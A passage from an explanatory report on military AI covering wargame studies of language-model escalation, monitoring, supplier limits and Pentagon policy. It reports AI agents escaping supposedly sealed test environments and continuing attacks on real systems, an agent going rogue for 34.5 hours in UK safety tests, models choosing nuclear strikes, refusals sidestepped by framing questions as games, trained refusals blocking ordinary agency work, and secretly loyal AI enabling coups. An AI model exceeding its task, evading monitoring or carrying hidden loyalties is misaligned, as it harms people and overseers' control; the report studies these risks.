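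Anthropic found something similar when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In three incidents, a model got out of a supposedly sealed environment and into a real organisation's systems. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave it some. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to treating them as part of a simulation. Only the newest model, a research prototype, stopped on its own, and Anthropic thought even that model had gone too far.

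Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs work out to about one in 47,000, and AISI's ten in 122 to about one in twelve. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably took place in environments that really were sealed, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a military agent would exceed its orders.

Many military systems could not behave like this. Software that recognises tanks in a drone's video can label a bus as a tank, but it can't look for another way to achieve its goal. The tests are more relevant to agents that choose their own steps, such as the hypothetical one that Cyber Command might use to disable an enemy brigade's supply server. If that agent couldn't get into the server, it might shut down the civilian power company that supplies the server's electricity. A lieutenant would probably know, without being told, that this was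 a different operation that needed its own order.

Armed forces can restrict an agent's network access more tightly than AISI did. But a military cyber unit has to let its agent reach and attack real networks, so its working conditions may be closer to AISI's test than to ordinary commercial use. Anthropic's incidents also show that describing an agent's surroundings in a prompt is a weak way to control it. A military agent trained and tested mainly in simulations could mistake a real war for another simulation.

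### When permitted steps add up

In a hypothetical border crisis, a regional commander wants to watch a hostile neighbour and protect his forces without appearing to prepare an attack. He lets planning software move units and use jammers on its own, as long as each action is on a list he has approved.

| Time | What the software does | Why the list allows it | What the neighbour sees |
|---|---|---|---|
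| 09:00 | Sends eight drones along the border | Reconnaissance | Unusually close surveillance |
| 09:08 | Jams a radar that is tracking the drones | Protection of friendly aircraft | Its early-warning radar stops working |
| 09:15 | Moves two missile batteries | Dispersal away from enemy artillery | Its command posts are now within range |
| 09:20 | Launches fighters and refuelling aircraft | Air patrol | Aircraft that could reach its capital |

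Within 20 minutes the neighbour sees what looks like the start of an air attack. Nobody ordered one, and an officer who checked each action against the list would have approved all four. Oktenli argues more generally that checking each action in isolation misses where the sequence is heading. He gives no military example of this, so the danger is plausible but undocumented.

Twenty kinds of permitted action make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, too many for the commander to forbid every dangerous combination. Limiting the result would be more practical. For example, he could forbid the software to jam the neighbour's early-warning radar while any missile battery is in range of the neighbour's command posts. He could also have an officer check every ten minutes how the whole force's position would look to the neighbour.

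Human staffs make this kind of mistake too. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from California while crews at the same base were preparing other missiles for war. Software could create such a pattern in minutes, before anyone at headquarters recognized it.

### The flash-war argument

If the neighbour also uses software to respond, each system's response could trigger another from the other side. One side jams a radar, the other side's software jams two in reply, and the first side's software classifies the jamming as preparation for an attack. In a "flash war", such exchanges would turn a small incident into a large battle before commanders understood what was happening.

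Fast responses cause a flash war only if they also grow stronger. Suppose each side's system answers whatever it detects with 20 per cent more force, and each answer takes three seconds. After 20 answers, or one minute, the response is 38 times as strong as the first act (1.2²⁰ ≈ 38). If each side instead answered with 10 per cent less force, the response after one minute would be about an eighth as strong as the first act.

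Writers often compare this with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. One firm's program began selling a very large number of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, and many other buyers withdrew. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9 per cent on the day, but it recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

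The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader, argues that military systems could interact in the same way. Software built to win a battle may escalate because that is the best immediate move, even if both sides end up worse off. Adding people does not guarantee restraint, since human traders also deepened the crash by selling in alarm. Some military writers treat the loss of political control as an advantage if it happens to the enemy. Annett writes that AI can "compress opportunities for political intervention" by speeding up commitment.

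The analogy works better for some weapons than for others. A trading program can issue thousands of orders at almost no cost, but a launcher runs out of missiles. If the first act in the example is one missile and each side has 60 within reach, one side would run out at the seventeenth answer, after about 50 seconds, provided its launchers could keep up. By then the other side would have fired 58. Finite stocks limit the size of the battle but may not give anyone time to stop it.

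Distance can give commanders time. A missile flying at 290 metres a second takes almost six minutes to cover 100 kilometres. If each side's system waits until a missile hits before firing back, 20 return shots take nearly two hours. If each system fires back as soon as it detects a launch, the flight time doesn't slow the exchange. Commanders choose between these settings in advance, and the slower one may mean losing launchers before they fire.

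Commanders can also let machines defend but not retaliate. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles gives the other side's software much less to respond to than one that also fires at the launchers. Or commanders can let software sound the alarm and leave the response to people. Defense One (2015) contrasts the 2010 crash with a night in 1983 when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a satellite warning of American nuclear missiles was false. Petrov could use his judgment because the satellites had no way to launch anything.

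In other ways, war is more dangerous than a market. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can order both sides' weapons to pause, or undo a missile strike. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, made the lack of such "circuit breakers" central to its warning about flash wars.

*Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty under which software on all sides would measure the growth in combatants, fronts and types of weapon, and suspend offensive action if the total rose too fast. Sensors would keep working so that commanders could see what was happening. According to the article, an aggressor might still achieve its aims while staying below the limit. Each side would also have to trust its enemy's software to suspend attacks, which would be difficult during a war.

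The analogy is strongest for cyber and electronic warfare, where an attack can cost little and arrive almost instantly. According to notes on Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, logistics slow physical war, whereas cyber conflict already moves at machine speed. An exchange that starts on networks could still spread to missiles if one side's software classified a loss of communications as the start of an attack.

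### What people and models do in wargames

There seems to be no public record of two opposing automated forces escalating a real conflict by themselves, so researchers have turned to wargames. In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, based on a game with human players. In the game, China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the lead author, Yuna Wong. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

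The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. This is worrying because a government that switches its weapons to automatic to look determined also gives its own commanders less time to prevent a mistake. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those of de-escalation. The game was a single exploratory one, so it can suggest how escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

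In a later study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries, all run by the same language model, over 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

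In that neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them 7 per cent of the time. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and all five models are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models.

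*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts in 48 teams and teams simulated by a language model responded to the same crisis scenario. In the scenario, American warships faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia.

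GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models could be more aggressive than the experts on some actions, but they were also more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, so the models simulated particular people poorly. Telling the experts that the AI weapon was accurate or inaccurate had no significant effect on their choices either.

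In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline.

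Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's games were accidents. The rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the player had chosen, to represent technical failure, miscommunication or unauthorised action. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and limited strikes in another, and the rule turned both into full-scale attacks. The opponent could see each attack but could not tell that it was accidental.

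If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 15 such actions is 79 per cent. In the tournament, 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident.

Payne's results probably exaggerate how readily the models would recommend nuclear weapons outside his game. Under his rules, the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a cautious player would tend to lose. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. He also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other scenario details, because he built the deadlines into particular scenarios.

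A later study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 scenarios, with different countries and wordings, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

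Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count nuclear use. Payne counts a game if either side used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and his games averaged about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games that long would include it. The deadlines, the opponents and the reward for escalating could account for much of the rest of the gap.

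### How far simulated players can be trusted

Simulated players' choices can change with irrelevant details of the prompt, such as the order of the answer options or the language. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times with the options in a different order, all five responses agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear launch decision and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

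That experiment also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model may therefore make choices in a game that it would refuse to make if an officer asked it directly. But an officer could get around the refusal by calling the question an exercise.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), human participants escalated as well as models, and both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Human players don't face real deaths in a game either, and a fair test of AI needs to compare it with people under the same rules.

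The language-model games provide little evidence about flash wars. Their players take turns with no time limit, and they choose national policy instead of controlling radars and launchers. The games are better evidence about the advice a commander might get. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options those humans see.

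### What could a commander notice in time?

A commander can stop a system without knowing why it is misbehaving, but only after noticing that something is wrong. The ratings below are rough judgments, based on the assumption that someone is watching the system.

| What is happening | Likely first sign | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Another sensor disagrees | Good before a planned strike, poor during a missile attack |
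| Enemy deception | Perhaps none, because the false data look normal | Poor without an independent source |
| An agent exceeds its task | Activity outside the networks or targets in its orders | Good if it takes hours, poor if it takes seconds |
| Permitted steps add up | The overall pattern, not any single step | Fair if someone watches the whole force |
| Automated forces feed each other | Exchanges become faster or larger | Poor on networks or when systems answer launches, better when they wait for impact |

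AISI's experience shows how much depends on live monitoring. Its most serious episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI's monitoring was not designed to follow the runs live, but AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its security team noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. A supervisor with a live view and authority to stop the run might have ended it on the first day. That supervisor could do little in the missile exchange that emptied a launcher in 50 seconds, because the only useful decisions in such an exchange come before it starts.

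Once the system has stopped, the commander does need to know the cause. Restarting it after a radar fault might be safe with the radar disconnected, but an enemy that has fooled the software can probably do it again. The other side will also want an explanation. Like Payne's players, it has seen only the attack, and a government that attacked deliberately could call it an accident. The system's logs might support a claim that the attack was accidental, but sharing them could show the enemy what makes the weapons fire.

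## Who outside the chain of command can limit what the AI does?

The company that makes an AI system can limit what commanders do with it by training it to refuse some requests and by declining to sell it for some uses. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disputed whether a supplier should have that power.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and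 mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also objected to surveillance, partly because AI makes it possible to monitor people in ways that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to obey existing law might not protect Americans. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department wanted neither use, Fox News reported. If so, the disagreement was more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the military would pursue them.

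On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on the 27th, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused. In a public statement he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

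On 27 February, the day before the United States attacked Iran, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred every military contractor from doing business with it. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The letter was narrower than his announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

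In the memo behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" and claimed that it had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an offer to relax the rules, and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operations. But this is probably the Pentagon's best concrete example, because a commander who needed an exception during an attack would still have had to wait for a company executive to answer the phone.

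Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly and had given it no chance to respond first. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation treated Anthropic as a suspected saboteur, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here".

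In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges upheld the other designation on 25 September. The law before them covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, whereas the law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority's test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic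 as supply chain risk*.

Every large American AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could cover them all. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the appeal ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it.

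### Refusal to sell, trained limits and remote shutdown

If a company refuses to sell a system for some use, commanders find out before any fighting starts and can buy another model or leave the task to people. Anthropic's two prohibitions worked much like this, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to stop the Pentagon from breaking the terms.

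A limit trained into a model still applies in combat, and it can block tasks that its designers never meant to block. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but a ship's crew under attack may have only seconds. The Pentagon tests each new model and can look for such refusals, but its testers can't try every situation, and they will soon have to test again as models change. "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," Katsas said at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon therefore has to trust a supplier's future choices as well as test its present model.

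Remote shutdown during an operation would be the most dangerous limit, because a commander could lose the system without warning. Anthropic gave Lin evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once the company delivers a model, it can't access, change or switch off that copy. An update means training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Government lawyers conceded in March that they had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

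Some suppliers can limit what a military's AI does. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut Starlink satellite coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022, and that troops lost communications and drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Although Starlink isn't AI, an army that uses an AI model on the maker's servers depends on the maker in the same way.

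### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially alter one without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers what a company is able to do, so a firm that kept a remote switch for disabling the system would not comply, even if it promised never to use it.

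As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report the waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

These clauses plainly rule out a remote kill switch and a secret update. They don't require a company to sell its model for every lawful use. That requirement comes from a January memo in which Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. NSPM-11 is less clear about a refusal that the company trained into the model and disclosed before the sale. The government would have accepted the model knowing about the refusal, but the refusal could still prevent a use. The approval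 rule could also cause trouble, because a maker that discovers its fielded model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers can't install a correction until an official agrees.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to decide.

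### The case for each side

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold technology or attach conditions to it is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The risk grows with the number of suppliers. If a targeting system combined models from five companies, a commander would need to know five sets of prohibitions and guess what each company meant by "autonomous warfare". People who like Anthropic's two prohibitions might object to another company's. For example, a firm with large sales in China could refuse to let American forces use its model to defend Taiwan.

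One argument for letting makers set limits is that they often know better than their customers where their products fail. In January 2026 Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing how the military ran its operations. An engine maker can decline to sell an engine for an aircraft that is too heavy for it without taking command of the air force. Warning the customer may not be enough. The US Army advised Patriot crews against automatic mode in the 1980s, but crews relied on it in the next war. Engineers who believe that a system will kill the wrong people also have a moral reason not to supply it, whatever the customer is legally entitled to do.

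The reliability argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. A model could be very good at watching Americans, and Anthropic objected partly to what a government might do with a system that worked. The argument also weakens as models improve, or if the military's own tests show that a model is reliable enough. But one company's refusal to sell does the government fairly little harm if it can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. Switching off a system in the middle of a battle is much harder to defend, because soldiers might die before anyone could replace it.

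### Soldiers who refuse

Relying on the government to ensure that AI is used lawfully assumes that the officials giving orders respect the law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that a system of human accountability "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances". If officials don't, the people who receive their orders may be the last check.

American service members must obey lawful orders, but an order is no defence if they knew it was unlawful or if any ordinary person would have known. German law forbids soldiers to carry out an order that would involve a crime. Israel's rule on unlawful orders comes from a massacre at Kafr Qasim in October 1956, when border police who had been ordered to shoot villagers breaking a new curfew killed about 50 people. Many of them were coming home from work and had not heard of the curfew. Officers near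 other villages had the same order but held their fire. If one piece of software had controlled the guns at every village, it would probably have done the same thing at all of them.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out, and that he told reinforcements on their way there not to cross a bridge. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it partly credited that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

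Refusing an order doesn't always stop it. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders replaced him and sent the army in anyway, though they had to find other people willing to carry out the order.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers to use force and officials to run the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. If AI systems could do both jobs, a head of government might replace these people with systems that obeyed only him. He could present this as ordinary modernisation, and even as respect for the chain of command.

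They also describe two routes that don't begin with open loyalty to a leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve a particular person, and that system might pass the loyalty on if it helped build its successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond. The group might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight.

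Davidson and his co-authors reason mostly about systems far more capable than today's, so readers can't judge from their argument how likely such a coup is. Even a small drone in Ukraine still needs a crew, and any crew member could refuse an order. AI is reducing the need for people sooner in headquarters, where Maven already lets a small staff do the targeting work of a much larger one. Far fewer people would therefore need to go along with an unlawful target list, and fewer would know it existed.

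NSPM-11 offers some protection against hidden loyalties in military AI, since it forbids companies to secretly change a fielded system. It offers much less protection against a president who openly orders the military to build a system loyal to him. A supplier could obstruct that plan by refusing to sell, at least until another company agreed to help. Davidson and his co-authors recommend buying military AI from several developers, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and making sure that it obeys the law and never answers to one person.

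### Can a machine refuse an unlawful order?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out that last idea in detail. It argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws even when the person in charge tells them to. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", because such an agent would commit crimes for its master. It sets the strictest standard for agents that exercise government power, which in its view should be shown to obey the law before a government deploys them.

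The hardest objection is that somebody has to decide what the machine will treat as lawful. If the executive branch decides, its lawyers can write an opinion approving a doubtful order, and engineers can train the machine to accept it. If the maker decides, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon recurs, and under the appeal court's reading the Pentagon could treat the trained refusal as manipulation. Judges would be more independent, but they usually rule long after force has been used. Congress could pass clear rules in advance, though it can't foresee every case. A ban on using force inside the parliament building would have helped in Seoul, but it would also stop a machine from rescuing lawmakers held hostage there by gunmen.

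The machine also has to recognise what it is doing. Troops in Seoul knew that the building in front of them was the parliament. A drone might have only coordinates and the label "hostile headquarters", and a leader planning a coup could supply both. An enemy could also fake signs of civilians so that the machine refused a lawful order.

Unlawful orders are probably rare in most armies, so even an accurate system built to refuse them could refuse many more lawful orders than unlawful ones. During a missile attack, one mistaken refusal could get a ship sunk. A mistaken refusal usually does much less harm when a government wants to use armed machines against its own citizens, because officials can often wait for a judge or send people instead. Built-in refusal therefore makes most sense for forces operating at home.

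Even there, anyone who controlled the software of a robotic force could use one update to retrain every machine not to refuse. Yoon had no comparable way to change the minds of all the soldiers he sent to the assembly.

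## What do law and policy require, and who answers when command fails?

Governments put the legal duties on the people who buy, authorise and use weapons, whether or not engineers can build a machine that refuses unlawful orders. In the United States, the most detailed duties for autonomous weapons come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Because the directive is department policy, a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

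### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The directive's central rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations weapons talks, American diplomats argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting, and can even differ between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service interprets the phrase as covering decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not as requiring manual control of it.

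An officer who orders drones to attack armoured vehicles in one valley until noon has exercised judgment, even if she never sees the vehicles they hit. If the Pentagon required a person to approve every attack, it would have to give up automatic missile defence on ships, where a crew may have less than two seconds to decide.

The U.S. Department of Defense requires limits on a weapon's attacks rather than human approval of each one. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other conditions that match what its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone that has lost its communications link may carry on within those limits.

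Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. After later software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" and a risk of unintended attacks that is acceptable "while meeting mission objectives", so officials decide how many mistakes are acceptable for each weapon.

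Some autonomous weapons also need senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the weapon. Before any unit receives it for operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. In the first review, the officials look mainly at designs and plans, and in the second, at test results. In both, they must confirm that lawyers have examined the weapon.

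The examples below are hypothetical, but the rules are those of the directive.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that attacks only the tank an operator selected | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Warship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew can stop it | No | Supervised local defence of a crewed vessel against objects |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat on operations | No | Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel |
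| Jammer that selects drones to jam by itself | No | Non-lethal and non-kinetic, used against objects |
| Base-defence gun that selects and shoots people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Drone that searches a road for lorries and attacks them | Yes | It selects its own targets, and the attack isn't local defence |

A commander can't turn an exempt weapon into a non-exempt one on his own authority. To use the warship's gun against people on a beach, for example, he would need specific approval for an autonomous weapon. However, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

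Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Small updates could add up to a weapon that nobody would have approved. The directive's test should catch this because it compares the weapon with the version officials approved, not with the previous update. But somebody has to keep making that comparison, and people may disagree about which changes are substantial.

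The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore doesn't apply to a cyber agent that wipes an enemy server, however much the agent decides for itself. It most likely doesn't cover decision-support software such as Maven either, so the Pentagon's most detailed rules on human judgment probably didn't apply to the software that recommended the school in Minab as a target.

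### The update and the new targeting doctrine

NSPM-11's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon seems not to have publicly announced a new version by the beginning of December, so it is unclear whether it missed the deadline or made the changes quietly. The White House had asked for a text that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and is reviewed every year, but not for any particular level of human control. It also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new rules may never become public. Congress should learn more than outsiders do, because the 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

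Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. An update could, for example, specify whether approval to attack a tank formation still applies after the tanks scatter.

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, and it has not released the document. Outsiders know about its contents from Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed the document and whose account NDTV republished. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

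The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. But the official's claim is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the older software in those systems doesn't count as AI. The word "critical" also lets the department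 decide which decisions need a person.

A vision in a doctrine manual does not authorise any weapon, and a weapon that needs senior review under Directive 3000.09 still needs it. But doctrine affects what staffs practise and what the services ask industry to build. This edition also warns against relying too heavily on AI output, and the chapter calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for complying with the law of war.

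### What GAO found in ten projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a rare look at whether AI projects follow the Pentagon's own principles. The auditors surveyed ten officials who work on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Some of these tools identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

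Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow six principles in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

That last answer isn't necessarily bad news, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for any. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team might not have decided how to monitor its system. Ten officials' accounts of their own work also can't show how often the other 290 or so projects fall short. Still, the three who didn't know about monitoring are a concern, because a commander may depend on monitoring to learn that a system has started to make new mistakes. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that go through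 senior review to have a monitoring regime before they are fielded. The 2021 principles have less force. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teams apply the principles, had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February. GAO recommended that the department deal with the understaffing and set clearer responsibilities and meeting schedules for its oversight of AI. The department agreed, but GAO told NPR that the department had not made the changes by 22 October.

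*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the small news blog Bureaucracy Times, relays further findings from the same audit. It reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. About 55 per cent were complete, against the department's target of 76 per cent for the previous fiscal year. The article adds that the department counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether responsible AI was being put into practice. The plan also matters for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in them to be consistent with it.

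Defense Secretary Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". An official who has to choose between a deadline and a monitoring plan can guess from this that his superiors will ask about the deadline.

### Britain and NATO

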